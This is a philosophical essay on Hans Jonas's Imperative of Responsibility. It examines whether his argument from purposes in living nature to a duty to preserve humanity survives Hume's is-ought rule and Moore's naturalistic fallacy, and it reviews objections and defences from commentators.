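# Hans Jonas's attempt to ground ethics in being, and the is-ought objection

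## What Jonas set out to prove and the rule against it

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born Jewish philosopher who taught for two decades at the New School for Social Research in New York. In his best-known book, *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984), he argued that people now alive have a duty to keep humanity in existence, and that this duty follows from what living things are. His ethics therefore depends on ontology, the study of what exists and of what it is for something to exist. His critics argue that this cannot work because facts about living things describe the world, and no number of such facts can establish a duty.

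Jonas wrote his doctorate at Marburg under Martin Heidegger, the leading figure of German existential philosophy, and spent his early career studying Gnosticism, a family of ancient religious movements that regarded the world as an alien place. He left Germany in 1933, returned at the end of the war as a soldier in the British Army's Jewish Brigade, and learned that his mother had died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, gives both personal and philosophical reasons for his break with Heidegger. Jonas never forgave his teacher's support for the Nazis, and he came to think that existential philosophy had made a dogma of nihilism, the view that life has no ultimate purpose or meaning, and had cut human beings off from the rest of nature much as the Gnostics had. He responded with *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), a philosophy of the organism in which even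 the simplest living thing has a stake in its own survival. He based his 1979 ethics on this account of life.

### Technology and the reach of older ethics

The diagnosis that opens the book goes back to a lecture, *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972), which starts from a chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone*. The chorus marvels at man, who ploughs the earth and nets the sea, yet it calls the Earth deathless and unwearied. Jonas thought this was accurate for most of history. Farmers and sailors could live off nature but could not do it lasting harm, so what they did to it raised no moral question. Morality covered what people did to one another, and mostly to people they could meet. In both "Love thy neighbour" and Kant's rule against treating anyone merely as a means, the person who acts and the person affected are alive at the same time. Nobody blamed a person for the remote effects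 of a well-meant and well-considered act.

Jonas thought these conditions no longer held. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, last for generations, accumulate, and are often irreversible. Each generation therefore acts in a situation that earlier technology has already altered, and past experience helps less and less. People's power to act has also outgrown their ability to predict the consequences. Slow, cumulative harm worried Jonas more than nuclear war. In a passage from the book's opening that Tibaldeo and Frogneux translate, he remarks that "sane fear" can avoid a sudden atomic holocaust with relative ease.

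Jonas also worried about outcomes other than extinction. In the lecture he described three ways human beings were becoming objects of their own technology: the indefinite extension of life, the control of behaviour by drugs or electrodes in the brain, and the genetic redesign of the species. Drugs that doctors use to relieve patients' distressing symptoms might, for example, come to be used by schools to make children want to learn. Jonas argued that this would cost the children some of their dignity as persons, regardless of consent or side effects.

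Jonas expressed the demands of the new situation as a command modelled on Kant's, the imperative of responsibility: act only in ways that are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He gave it three other wordings, one of which tells people to include "the future wholeness of Man" among the things they will. The command requires that people continue to exist ("permanence") and that they remain human in the sense that matters to him ("genuine"), which is above all that they can still take responsibility for what they do. He meant it more for public policy than for private conduct, since only collective action has effects on this scale.

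### Why the duty needed a new ground

Kant's test could not establish this command. Kant asks whether a person can will, without self-contradiction, that everyone act on the same principle. Jonas saw no contradiction in the idea of humanity coming to an end, or in making people now living happy by means that leave no later generations, though such a choice may be monstrous. He could not appeal to happiness either, because he held that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness. A utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the happiness in them, would reject that.

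Rights also seemed unable to ground a duty to future people. People ordinarily owe things to others who can claim them or do something in return. Those who do not yet exist can do neither, and *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) quotes Jonas's conclusion that the new duty "must be independent of any idea of a right". The hardest case is whether there should be future people at all. Present acts can damage the interests of a child who will be born, but a person who is never conceived has no interests to damage. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung*, cites Jonas's admission that a duty towards what does not exist, and has no claim to exist, is hard to justify in theory and perhaps impossible to justify without religion. Oliveira (2012), in *Por que uma ética do futuro precisa de uma fundamentação ontológica*, argues that Jonas turns to ontology because this reciprocity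 is missing. A duty that cannot rest on a relation between two parties has to rest on something about being itself.

Fear fails because, although it restrains people when a harm may reach them, it weakens as the harm recedes into the future. Politics fails because elected governments answer to present interests. As Jonas put it, "The non-existent has no lobby." He suspected that only a sense of the sacred, which absolutely forbids certain acts, might be strong enough to restrain people. But people cannot summon faith just because it would support ethics. They still need ethics without it, because they go on acting.

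That left reason as a possible basis for ethics, and in 1972 Jonas admitted he was stuck. Science had supplied the new powers and also discredited the idea that nature contains any norms for governing them. He even conceded that the claim that there ought always to be a human world was as "persuasive and undemonstrable" as the claim that some world is better than none. In 1979 he offered an argument for the first claim.

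### Hume's rule and Moore's fallacy

Oliveira notes that to make his argument, Jonas had to reject two principles he called dogmas: that there is no metaphysical truth, and that no path leads from "is" to "ought". According to the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, Jonas thinks both hold only for someone who already assumes that nature has no value.

The is-ought rule derives from a complaint David Hume made in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observed that writers on morals reason for a while about God or human affairs in statements joined by "is", then begin to write "ought" without warning. Because "ought" expresses a new relation, he argued, they should explain how it follows from statements that contain nothing of the kind. Later philosophers turned this complaint into a stricter rule that premises stating only facts do not entail a conclusion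 about what ought to be done.

Earlier in the same discussion, Hume gives an example that suits Jonas's subject. An oak drops a seed, and the sapling that grows from it eventually overtops and kills the parent tree. The relation of offspring to parent is the same as in parricide, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume concludes that the wrongness of parricide cannot consist in that relation.

The rule forbids only the claim that an "ought" follows from facts alone. If someone adds a premise that already contains an "ought", the conclusion can follow.

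The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore raised a different objection. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that goodness is a simple property that cannot be defined in other terms. Anyone who defines "good" as some other property, such as being natural or being desired, commits what he called the naturalistic fallacy. Despite its name, the fallacy also covers metaphysical definitions (*Moore’s Moral Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005), so Jonas does not escape Moore's objection merely by doing metaphysics instead of biology.

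Moore's test for the fallacy is the open-question argument. Suppose someone proposes that "good" means "pleasant". Then "pleasure is good" would mean only that pleasure is pleasure, and it would be a contradiction to call something pleasant but not good. Neither seems true. A competent speaker who knows that a thing is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good, so Moore concluded that goodness and pleasantness are different things.

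Philosophers still dispute how much the test proves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports nothing close to a consensus. One old objection is that the test assumes what it should prove, since whoever offers the definition will deny that the question is open. Another is that two different concepts can pick out the same thing, as chemists discovered with "water" and "H2O". Goodness might likewise be identical with some natural property, even though no reflection on the word reveals it. Defenders of Moore reply that the idea of water is the idea of whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, which leaves a gap for science to fill, while the idea of goodness leaves no such gap.

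Moore had defined what one ought to do as what will produce the most good. Bertrand Russell applied Moore's own test to this definition, pointing out that it is an open question whether one ought to do what will produce the most good. Moore conceded the point and treated "ought" as a separate concept. An argument from nature to duty may therefore have to justify two steps, one from fact to goodness and another from goodness to "ought".

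Commentators on Jonas sometimes run Hume's rule and Moore's fallacy together. Theis, for one, uses Moore's label for the inference from "is" to "ought". A small example keeps them apart:

- This organism strives to live.
- Therefore it ought to be preserved.

The conclusion does not follow under Hume's rule, because the argument lacks the premise that *whatever strives to live ought to be preserved*. Adding that premise makes the inference valid, and the dispute is then about whether the premise is true. Someone might defend it by defining "good" as "what a living thing strives for", so that the organism's survival is good, and adding that people ought to preserve what is good. This defense respects Hume's rule but faces Moore's objection, since a person can grant that a malaria parasite strives to live and still ask, without confusion, whether its survival is good. Someone who infers "ought"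 directly from "strives", without defining "good", breaks Hume's rule but does not commit Moore's fallacy.

### The argument in five steps

Jonas did not number the steps of his argument. A reconstruction, with numbering that is not his, runs as follows:

1. Purposes exist in living nature, not only in human minds.
2. The capacity to have purposes is good in itself.
3. What is good in itself ought to exist.
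4. Whoever knowingly has power over such a thing ought to protect it.
5. Human beings, who alone can bear responsibility, must first ensure that humanity continues.

Other reconstructions differ. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* begins with the concept of the good and only then looks for something in the world that fits it. In *Hans Jonas*, Young identifies the good-in-itself with nature's "volition" towards conscious life, whereas in step 2 it is the capacity for purposes as such. Starting from purposes at least matches the order of Jonas's book, which covers ends in nature in the third chapter and the good and the "ought" in the fourth.

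In step 1, Jonas claims that all living things, conscious or not, are purposive, meaning directed at an end. He has to show that a bacterium or a plant really has ends, and that talk of ends is more than convenient shorthand for chemistry. This step doesn't yet use "ought" or "good", so neither Hume's rule nor Moore's test applies to it. But he may be claiming more about nature than anyone can know.

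Step 2 introduces value. A thing is good-in-itself if its value does not depend on anyone's wanting or using it. Chernilo quotes the passage in which Jonas states what he calls an "ontological axiom", that a world with purposes is better in itself than a world without any. Jonas needs a reason to accept the axiom that does not rely on a hidden definition. He also has to get from what is good for an organism to what is good without qualification. Moore thought that people know the basic truths about goodness directly, without inferring them from anything else, so he could not object to an axiom as such, but he would ask whether this one is among those truths.

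Step 3 says that goodness brings an "ought" with it. According to a sentence quoted in *Responsibility to Others in the Future*, Jonas thinks the concept of the good includes a demand that any possible good thing become actual. If he is right about the concept, step 3 needs no separate argument, but step 2 has to establish goodness in this sense. Otherwise, step 3 needs an argument of its own.

Step 4 moves from an ought-to-be, the claim that a thing should exist, to an ought-to-do, the claim that an agent has a duty to act. The first can be true without the second. Perhaps a rare orchid on a cliff that nobody can reach ought to exist, but nobody has a duty to look after it. In a later book, Jonas said that the duty arises when the thing is vulnerable and within the agent's power. He has to show why these conditions are enough to bind a person who does not care about the thing, and what the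 duty requires when living things survive by consuming one another.

Step 5 narrows the concern from all life to humanity, and it requires more than any other step. It only works if human beings alone can bear responsibility, and Jonas must explain why the survival of that capacity comes before the survival of other creatures with purposes of their own. He must also get from protecting what exists to bringing about people who would otherwise never exist, which he attempts by making the duty one to the "Idea of Man" and not to any future individual. Finally, because Jonas forbade any gamble with humanity's existence, his argument must make human survival more than one good to be weighed against others.

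## The first step: showing that nature contains purposes

Jonas had most of the material for step 1 before he wrote on ethics. In *The Phenomenon of Life* he located purpose in metabolism, the process by which a living thing takes in matter, turns it into part of itself and expels what it cannot use. A stone persists by keeping the same matter, but a bacterium must keep replacing its matter to stay alive. Its identity therefore lies in its form, the organisation that persists as its matter changes.

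An organism is therefore free of any particular matter, since it can lose all its present molecules and survive, but it always needs more. Jonas called this combination "needful freedom", and Chernilo quotes his remark that the organism's ability to change its matter comes with "the irresistible necessity for it to do so". This freedom does not involve choice. Franzini Tibaldeo explains in *From Dualism to the Preservation of Ambivalence* that existence is a task at which an organism can fail. Dinneen (2014) describes in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* how Jonas moved from this idea to purpose. Because death always threatens, a living thing must act to keep itself in being, and Jonas concluded that its own existence is its concern.

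### Four examples

In *El principio de responsabilidad*, the Spanish edition of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas (1979) examines purpose through the examples of a hammer, a court of law, walking and the digestive organs. He defines an end as whatever answers the question "what for?", and he insists that recognising a thing's end does not mean approving of it. Someone may regret that lions are not vegetarians and still see that a lion's gut is for digesting meat. For each example, Jonas asks whose end it is.

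Hammering is part of the idea of a hammer, and the idea came before the object. But the idea was the maker's, and the maker could not transfer it to the tool. Likewise, measuring time is the purpose of the people who make and use a clock, not of the clock itself. A hammer needs no awareness to do its work, though it would not exist if some aware being had not wanted it.

A court is also a human product, but its working parts are people, who must adopt the end of doing justice for the court to exist. Jonas blames the clockmaker when a clock runs slow, but the judge when a court errs. A visitor who saw only the robes, wigs and papers would not understand what was happening. A court's end therefore exists inside it and requires awareness, but it is still a human end. *Sobre os fins e sua posição no ser* (Silva 2011) discusses only the hammer and the court and concludes that ends lie on the human,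 subjective side. Jonas notes at the same point in the chapter that this result would suit the modern belief that only human beings have purposes. He needs the other two examples to argue that purposes exist beyond human beings.

The walker, not the legs, decides where to go. A person can give a chain of reasons for walking, such as to reach a place in order to meet a friend, talk something over and come to a decision. A cat stalking a mouse has no such chain in mind. Jonas thinks it foresees its next move at most, and that hunger connects its moves into a sequence. The end is still the cat's own, and having it requires feeling but not reflection.

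Jonas holds that digestion has an end, the life of the whole organism, and that this end belongs to the organism even where there is no awareness at all. Nobody decides to digest, and many organisms that take in food have no brain. His ethics depends on this case, but he admits that he cannot offer the same assurance here as he did for walking.

### Feedback machines

Jonas describes in detail an objection to his example of the cat. An opponent can use cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, to describe the cat's hunt without mentioning hunger. A shortage in the cat's metabolism sets off secretions and nerve signals, the image of the mouse triggers a prepared pattern of movement, feedback from the senses steers it, and eating restores the balance. A thermostat corrects a room's temperature in much the same way. If pursuing an end involves nothing more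 than this, then either thermostats have ends or cats do not.

Jonas answered that a feedback machine carries out an end without having one. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees because somebody wants the room warm, and it would go on existing if the room were cold, whereas a cat that catches nothing starves. Metabolism explains the difference, because an organism's activity maintains the organism itself, while a thermostat's activity does not maintain the thermostat.

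Jonas also applies the cybernetic description to the people who give it. Human thought involves brain processes too, so if a cat's feelings have no influence on what the cat does, a scientist's reasoning has no influence on what the scientist writes down. Jonas thinks nobody who trusts their own conclusions could accept this. He refers readers to a separate study for the full defence of the mind's power over the body, and asks them to take its result on trust. The study's positive proposal is a model in which the mind affects the body without breaking the laws of physics. Jonas claims only that the model is possible, which he thinks is enough because the only reason anyone had for denying the mind's influence was that physics seemed to rule it out.

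### The argument from continuity

To get from the cat to the digestive organ, Jonas reasons roughly as follows:

- Human purposes are real, and they affect what happens.
- Human beings evolved within nature.
- Nature cannot produce something wholly foreign to itself.
- So purpose, or something like it, was in nature before there were human beings.

Most of the disagreement is over the third premise, which Jonas defends by attacking the alternatives. One alternative is dualism, which holds that the soul enters nature from outside once evolution has prepared a suitable body. Jonas finds this close to grotesque when applied to an amoeba, or to whatever organism first had feeling. He adds that nobody has encountered mind without matter, though everyone is familiar with mindless matter.

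The other alternative is emergence, which Jonas associates with the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan. On this view, new properties appear in leaps once matter reaches a certain level of organisation, and nothing at the lower level anticipates them. Jonas accepts this for new qualities that do not affect the lower level. But purposes do affect it, since a person who decides to walk moves their legs. He thinks a defender of emergence must therefore either deny that purposes have effects or admit that the lower level was already disposed towards purpose.

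The Center for Humans and Nature describes Jonas's method as working backwards from human beings, in whom purpose is plainest, to the simpler nature they came from. He does not offer his account of purpose in nature as a rival to scientific explanation, and he agrees that biologists do well to leave purposes out when they trace causes. But he thinks they would be wrong to conclude that purposes do not exist just because this method is useful.

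Jonas's attack on emergence doesn't fix a weak point in his argument. A single water molecule is not liquid, and nobody infers that it must contain hidden liquidity. Jonas would say that liquidity is only a new arrangement of molecules, while purpose is a new kind of cause. But many materialists think a purpose is also an arrangement of matter, a brain state that has effects as other brain states do. If they are right, purposes can be real and still exist only where matter is arranged in the right way.

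Even if the third premise is true, it may give Jonas less than he wants. The ability to produce purposes is not itself a purpose, just as flour's ability to become bread is not itself bread. Jonas sometimes asks only for a "disposition" in nature to bring forth purposes, and anyone who accepts evolution will grant that matter was able to produce beings with purposes.

The continuity between humans and other animals counts heavily against the view that only humans have purposes. Cats resemble people in nerves, behaviour and descent, and Jonas remarks that denying that cats have feelings will look ridiculous to anyone who has a dog. A bacterium resembles people much less, so the case that it has purposes must rest mainly on its metabolism.

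### Three claims about purpose in nature

Vogel (2017), in *Evolution and the meaning of being*, separates claims that Jonas's own prose often runs together. In order of rising strength, they are:

- Organisms have ends.
- Evolution tends towards freedom and mind.
- Matter itself strives towards life. In his last writings Jonas called this striving "cosmogonic eros", a desire at work in the origin of the world.

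Metabolism and continuity both support the claim that organisms have ends. To argue that evolution has a tendency, Jonas compared living things. A plant deals with what touches it, while an animal perceives food at a distance and moves towards it, so the animal lives in a wider space and has to span the time between wanting food and getting it. Human beings can also imagine what is absent and take responsibility. Jonas called this progress, and he measured it by the kind of life that lasts rather than by how long it lasts.

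Jonas's only argument for cosmogonic eros is continuity. The same matter that makes up suns and planets has produced pleasure and fear, and he refused to believe that beings who care could come from something that does not care. In the 1979 book he is more guarded. He attributes to nature a kind of willing that needs no knowledge and no idea of a goal, and that makes use of favourable physical conditions when they occur. He considers whether all matter has something psychic in it, but remarks that such speculations go much further than he needs. Vogel regards both the progress of evolution and the striving of matter as conjectures that are consistent with the biological facts but cannot be proved.

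### Objections and replies

Darwin's theory offers an explanation of why organisms look purposeful. Organisms vary at random, the better-equipped leave more offspring, and over many generations this produces eyes and kidneys that seem designed for their work. Jonas accepted evolution as a fact and natural selection as a logical consequence of competition among creatures that differ. He also found it odd that the standard view makes an organism less purposive than a machine, since a machine has a maker with a purpose.

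This objection is most damaging to the idea of progress. Vogel quotes the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who argued that selection produces only adaptation to local conditions, and that these conditions change in no particular direction. A parasite reduced to little more than a bag of feeding and reproductive tissue may be as well adapted as a lion and as likely to last. Jonas could reply that he was ranking forms of life by their freedom, not their success. That would be a fair defence of the ranking, but it wouldn't show that life tends towards greater freedom. Life began simple, so undirected change would in time produce some more complicated creatures even if nothing favoured them.

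Natural selection is less of a threat to the claim that organisms have ends. Farrell (2010), in *Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, defends Jonas by treating chance and purpose as compatible. On this account, life arose by accident and serves no purpose beyond itself, but evolution gave living things the purpose of surviving. How a creature came to have a feature is a separate question from what that feature is now. Selection also shaped the human brain, yet few people conclude from this that human purposes are only apparent. Selection also requires organisms that already maintain themselves and reproduce, so it can't fully explain self-maintenance. Darwin's theory therefore leaves open whether even a bacterium has ends.

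Another charge is that Jonas reads human experience into cells. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward made it in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science* (2016) because enactivism, a school of cognitive science, had built on Jonas's account of the organism. Jonas partly invites the charge by writing in *The Phenomenon of Life* that there is no teleology (directedness at ends) without "inwardness", and that "life can be known only by life". People know hunger and fear from their own experience, and he thought it perverse to ignore that knowledge when studying other organisms.

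In 1979 Jonas answered that the charge rests on a misunderstanding of what he means by an end. He agrees that it would be ridiculous to attribute purposes to the digestive organs if that meant attributing thoughts to them. But he argues that people know of obscure urges and unconscious wishes even in themselves, and that in simpler animals the ability to picture a goal probably disappears before appetite does. This argument helps with simple animals, but "appetite" and "concern" are still words from human life when applied to a single cell, and Jonas has no independent evidence that anything in the cell corresponds to them.

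A more cautious version of his claim avoids these words. An organism produces and repairs the parts that do the producing and repairing, and it stops existing if the process fails. In *Life after Kant* (2002), Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela drew on Jonas to argue that this self-production is real purposiveness and not just an appearance to the observer. Varela had earlier developed the theory of self-production with Humberto Maturana, and at that time both denied that living systems have purposes. The two positions rested on much the same biology, so the biology alone cannot have settled the question.

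Like an organism, a candle flame keeps its shape while matter passes through it, and it goes out when the supply stops. If self-maintenance were enough for having ends, the flame would have them. But a flame does nothing about a shortage of wax, whereas a bacterium can change its movement or chemistry when food runs low. It seems reasonable to call survival the bacterium's end in this sense, as long as the word doesn't imply that the bacterium feels anything.

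Vogel himself worries that Jonas's philosophy of nature is theology in disguise. Jonas wrote of a "creative intention" and of nature's "intentions concerning us", and intentions normally belong to someone. Vogel finds it hard to see how becoming alive could be important to matter that has neither life nor mind. He also points out that late in life Jonas doubted that matter alone could give rise to reason, and posited a creator who had planted sleeping mind in it. Franzini Tibaldeo recounts a myth Jonas told elsewhere, about a God who gave up his power so that the world could develop by itself.

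In the 1979 book Jonas claims to need no religious premise. He argues that even a believer holds that God made the world because its existence is good. Whether the world ought to exist is therefore a separate question from who made it, and philosophers have to answer the first question with or without faith. Vogel adds in Jonas's defense that the creator in the late writings explains how mind got into nature but does not dictate the content of the duty, and that one might locate the creative source within nature instead of behind it. Jonas's reply protects the ethics better than it protects cosmogonic eros, because a source within nature would need a mind to have intentions in any ordinary sense, and a source with a mind would be much like God.

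### Which claim the later steps need

Jonas's ethics does not need the two stronger claims. He says himself that it would be enough if purpose had begun with life, and if life had begun by chance. Step 2 concerns the worth of being able to have purposes, so it needs beings that have them, whether or not matter had purposes before life began. Steps 3 and 4 add no claims about the history of the universe. Step 5 gives human beings a special place, but Jonas can argue for that from their present abilities, without supposing that evolution was heading towards them.

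Retreating to the weakest claim does create problems for Jonas's argument. In the fourth chapter he writes that being affirms itself wherever there is purpose, but if only organisms have ends, it would be more accurate to say that organisms maintain themselves. The cautious account of a bacterium's ends also leaves out feeling and concern, which makes it easier to defend as biology but harder to use as a reason for calling the bacterium's purposiveness good.

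## From purpose to value and from value to duty

Even if a bacterium has ends, it doesn't follow that having them is good. Jonas starts with a modest kind of value, which is how well a thing serves its end. As Theis explains, anyone who knows what the thing is for can judge this, whatever their tastes. A hammer with a loose head, for example, is a bad hammer. Similarly, an organism does well when it reaches its ends and badly when it fails, so Jonas concludes that a world with purposes also has values.

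Values of this kind are always relative to some end, whether or not that end is good. A thumbscrew is good if it causes severe pain, and damp walls are good for mould. Jonas therefore asks whether nature's having a purpose is enough to justify that purpose. He answers at first that nature's purposes take precedence over private human wishes, as the whole does over its parts, the lasting over the fleeting and the mighty over the tiny. Theis finds this answer abrupt, and it is also unconvincing, since something can be large and long-lasting but still bad. Jonas relies more on his ontological axiom, which does not refer to any particular end.

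### The ontological axiom

Jonas's axiom is that the capacity to have purposes is good, whatever the purposes are. A poisoner's aim is bad, but for Jonas it is still good that there are beings who can have aims. Dinneen quotes Jonas's claim that people know "with intuitive certainty" that this capacity is "infinitely superior to any purposelessness of being". Theis adds that Jonas was unsure whether the claim was analytic (true by virtue of its terms) or synthetic (adding something the terms do not contain).

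Jonas did offer some support for the axiom. Chernilo quotes his remark that whoever rejects it ends up with "the paradox of a purpose-denying purpose". If someone thinks it would be better if nothing had purposes, and so tries to free himself from all desire, then freedom from desire is now his purpose, and he treats at least one purpose as worth having. This may be a problem for a person who acts on the view, but not for someone who merely believes it. Even the person who acts on it may be consistent, because he can value his purpose only as a means of getting rid of purposes, just as foresters burn strips of land to stop wildfires without thinking that fire is good in itself.

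Jonas also compared being with nothingness. According to *Responsibility to Others in the Future*, he argued that only something that exists can be good or bad. He thought that this capacity for value is itself a value, and that it makes any world preferable to none, even a world whose actual contents are bad. But if nothingness cannot have value, it is hard to see how a world could be better than it. Someone who imagines a world of unrelieved torment may well prefer that there be nothing. Jonas gives that person no reason to reconsider, because he already counts the mere possibility of value as a good.

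Jonas seems to have known that he had not proved the axiom. In an endnote that Dinneen reproduces, he called it "somewhat of an argumentum ad hominem", an argument that works on its hearer because it "exploits a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives". He added that this bias might restore some balance, since philosophy had long engaged only with natural science and itself. Elsewhere he wrote that accepting the axiom is perhaps a "matter of ultimate metaphysical choice".

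Dinneen reads the endnote as a sign of political rhetoric, not as a confession to a fallacy. He suggests that Jonas put forward his axioms out of political urgency rather than philosophical certainty. On any reading, Jonas concedes that a person can reject the axiom without contradiction. This undercuts his own charge of paradox, since a self-contradictory view would not be logically possible.

Jonas also needs the axiom to get from "good for the organism" to "good". In Chernilo's account, every living thing values its own continuation, and because this is true of all of them regardless of what humans think, their continuation is an objective value. This doesn't follow, because the only objective fact here is that organisms pursue survival. Every runner in a race wants to win, whatever the spectators think, but that doesn't make any runner's victory good.

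Moore would ask here whether a bacterium's survival is good, even granted that the bacterium pursues it. Jonas can avoid the naturalistic fallacy by saying that his axiom does not define "good", but then he can answer Moore only by appealing to the intuition.

### From what is good to what someone must do

Jonas rests step 3 on the concept of the good, which he thinks includes a demand to become real. The demand becomes an "ought" when there is a will that can hear it and act on it.

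A person might agree that purposiveness is good, in the sense of admirable, without thinking that every possible instance of it ought to exist. There are countless possible species and children, and the world has room for few of them. Jonas therefore has to allow that one demand to exist can outweigh another, and he needs some way of weighing them.

In step 4, the demand falls on whoever has power over a vulnerable thing, and Jonas thought the duty more binding if the agent had chosen that power. But vulnerability and power create a duty only if the thing ought to exist. A police officer holding a burglar's fragile tools, for example, has no duty to preserve them.

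Jonas thought that knowing one's duty was not enough to make anyone act. Kant had found the missing motive in respect for the moral law itself, but Jonas found it in a feeling of responsibility, which a vulnerable thing arouses in the person who has power over it. Theis stresses that this feeling is not the basis of the duty. Someone who felt nothing would still have the duty, but would be less likely to do it.

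### The newborn

Jonas's model case is a newborn baby. He wrote that its "mere breathing" addresses an "ought" to everyone around it to take care of it. He thought that a single case in which "is" and "ought" coincide would refute the is-ought rule, and that anyone could see that they coincide in the newborn: "Look and you know." The baby cannot keep itself alive, and Jonas held that its parents, by bringing it into existence, implicitly promised not to let it fall back into nothing. Theis explains that their responsibility covers every part of the child's life and allows no breaks.

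Few people would deny that someone must look after a baby, but it is disputed whether the facts alone establish that duty. A full description of the baby's breathing, temperature and need for milk would entail only that the baby will die without care. People who conclude that they must feed it also believe that its death would be bad.

*Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that some people may feel nothing in front of a newborn, and that even one such person would mean that Jonas's view isn't universally valid. That doesn't follow, because Jonas never made the duty depend on the feeling. Someone may fail to see a duty that exists, just as a colour-blind person may fail to see that a tomato is red. A colour-blind person can check the colour with an instrument, though. Jonas has no comparable test to offer someone who looks at the baby and sees no duty, so his example persuades only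 those who already value the baby.

Jonas also says that nature has "powerfully implanted" parental care in human beings. This helps explain why the feeling is so common, but it doesn't show that it is right. Sganzerla (2013) describes the difficulty in *Biologização do ser moral em Hans Jonas* when explaining the naturalistic fallacy. If protecting one's offspring is right because it is natural, then the victory of the strong over the weak seems right too, unless some further standard separates the two.

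It is also unclear how far the example extends. The baby exists because of its parents, but nobody created the bacterium, and people of the distant future do not exist yet. Farrell, who defends Jonas, still finds a gap here, because Jonas modelled political responsibility on parenthood but gave no account of sexual reproduction in his theory of human nature.

### Why human beings come first

Jonas wrote that every living thing "is its own end which needs no further justification". He held that human beings have nothing over the others except that they alone can be responsible for them. Their priority therefore doesn't rest on intelligence or happiness. As *Responsibility to Others in the Future* reconstructs it, the argument runs:

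- Responsibility exists only if someone can bear it.
- Only human beings can bear it.
- So if humanity dies out, responsibility disappears from the world.
- Whoever bears responsibility must above all preserve the possibility of responsibility.
- So there must be human beings in the future.

The fourth premise is doubtful. A duty to keep one's promises is not a duty to make sure that people will always make promises. Likewise, a duty to look after vulnerable things doesn't require that there always be someone who has that duty.

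Other living things managed without guardians for billions of years, and human technology is now the main threat to them. So if Jonas argued that humans are needed to guard other life, one could reply that human extinction might protect it better. He needs the further claim that a world with responsible beings is better than a world with only bacteria, plants and cats. That may well be true, but the ontological axiom doesn't establish it, because both worlds contain purposes.

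Jonas also granted that no command could have called human beings into existence. They may have arisen by "blind chance", and the imperative binds them only once they exist. This seems to be in tension with step 3, where a merely possible good already demands to become actual. He can reconcile the two by saying that before there were people, no one could recognize the demand, so it was not yet anyone's duty.

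*Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects instead that Jonas never explains why no other animal could set its own interests aside, and that his view could therefore become a dogmatic humanism. If some animals can set their interests aside to a degree, human priority would also be a matter of degree. Sganzerla reports that the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur thought biology could help to justify keeping humanity in existence, but was not enough to establish what makes a human life authentic. The imperative of responsibility requires both, since it calls for "genuine" human life.

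### Jonas's reply to the is-ought rule

Jonas thought that the is-ought rule assumed what it was supposed to show. If one first defines being as free of value, no "ought" follows from it, but he called that conclusion trivial. He argued that the definition comes from the natural sciences, and that treating it as the only possible concept of being is a metaphysical position. Jan Schmidt endorses this reply in his chapter *Aktualität der Grundlagenreflexion in der Ethik* (2017), and thinks that once the circularity is exposed, Jonas and his critics start on equal terms.

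Jonas's reply works against anyone who argues that nature has no value because none appears in physics. But the is-ought rule concerns which conclusions follow from which premises, and it doesn't depend on a value-free picture of nature. A person can believe that nature is full of value and still accept that "this organism strives to live" does not entail "this organism ought to live".

If Jonas's ontological axiom expresses a value, his conclusion rests on a premise that already contains one, and he has not derived an "ought" from a bare "is". If the axiom only describes a fact, such as that living things act to stay alive, the gap between that fact and a duty remains. Jonas plainly meant the axiom as a claim about value, so his argument is consistent with Hume's rule and does not refute it. Whether an "ought" can be derived from being depends trivially on whether being is defined to include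 value.

### What the defences rescue

Sganzerla accepts much of this but denies that it harms Jonas. Another commentator, Comín, had accused Jonas of inferring that human beings ought to be responsible from the fact that they can be. Sganzerla replies that Jonas makes no such inference, because he is describing a single reality in which being already contains the duty. Sganzerla also cites Karl-Otto Apel, a German philosopher and critic of Jonas, who agreed that the charge of fallacy fails because Jonas never treats nature as neutral. But Apel thought Kant's case against dogmatic metaphysics still applied, because Jonas was claiming knowledge about being that reason cannot supply.

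On this defence, Jonas makes no invalid inference, but he also no longer derives duty from being. If someone doesn't find the duty in being, he cannot lead them to it from premises they already accept. Sganzerla also writes that human beings have to be responsible because they *are* responsible, which uses "responsible" in two senses. A father who abandons his child is responsible in that others can hold him to account, but he behaves irresponsibly. His accountability does not settle what he owes the child.

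Ricoeur's defence, which Sganzerla also reports, is narrower and more successful. Jonas asks people to protect life, not to imitate nature, because life is fragile and human action now endangers it. Nature's frequent cruelty is therefore no objection to his view. But he still has to show that fragile life is worth protecting.

Morris (2013), in *Hans Jonas's Ethic of Responsibility*, reads Jonas as bridging the gap through phenomenology, the careful description of things as people experience them, which he applied to biology. She also defends his view that ethics involves emotion as well as reason. This helps explain how people come to recognise value in living things, since they know from their own case what it is to need and to fear. But it offers no proof to someone who lacks the emotion, and it helps less with organisms that may feel nothing.

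Schmidt defends the link between Jonas's philosophy of nature and his ethics. In *Defending Hans Jonas' Environmental Ethics*, Schmidt (2013) answers four objections, including one to Jonas's justification, and judges most of them less sound than claimed. He still calls the justification "a bit weak". In the 2017 chapter, he admits that the argument from the newborn to more distant duties has gaps, and he values the idea of a purposive nature as a framework that can orient ethics without a strict derivation. He may be right that people who see a forest as mere raw material will treat it worse. That would make Jonas's picture of nature useful, but it wouldn't show that the picture is true.

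Farrell argues that ethics needs an account like Jonas's, because Kant's theory and utilitarianism supply principles without goals, and an account of the good life has to draw on biology. If he is right, philosophers have a reason to look for such an account, but they would still need evidence that Jonas had found it.

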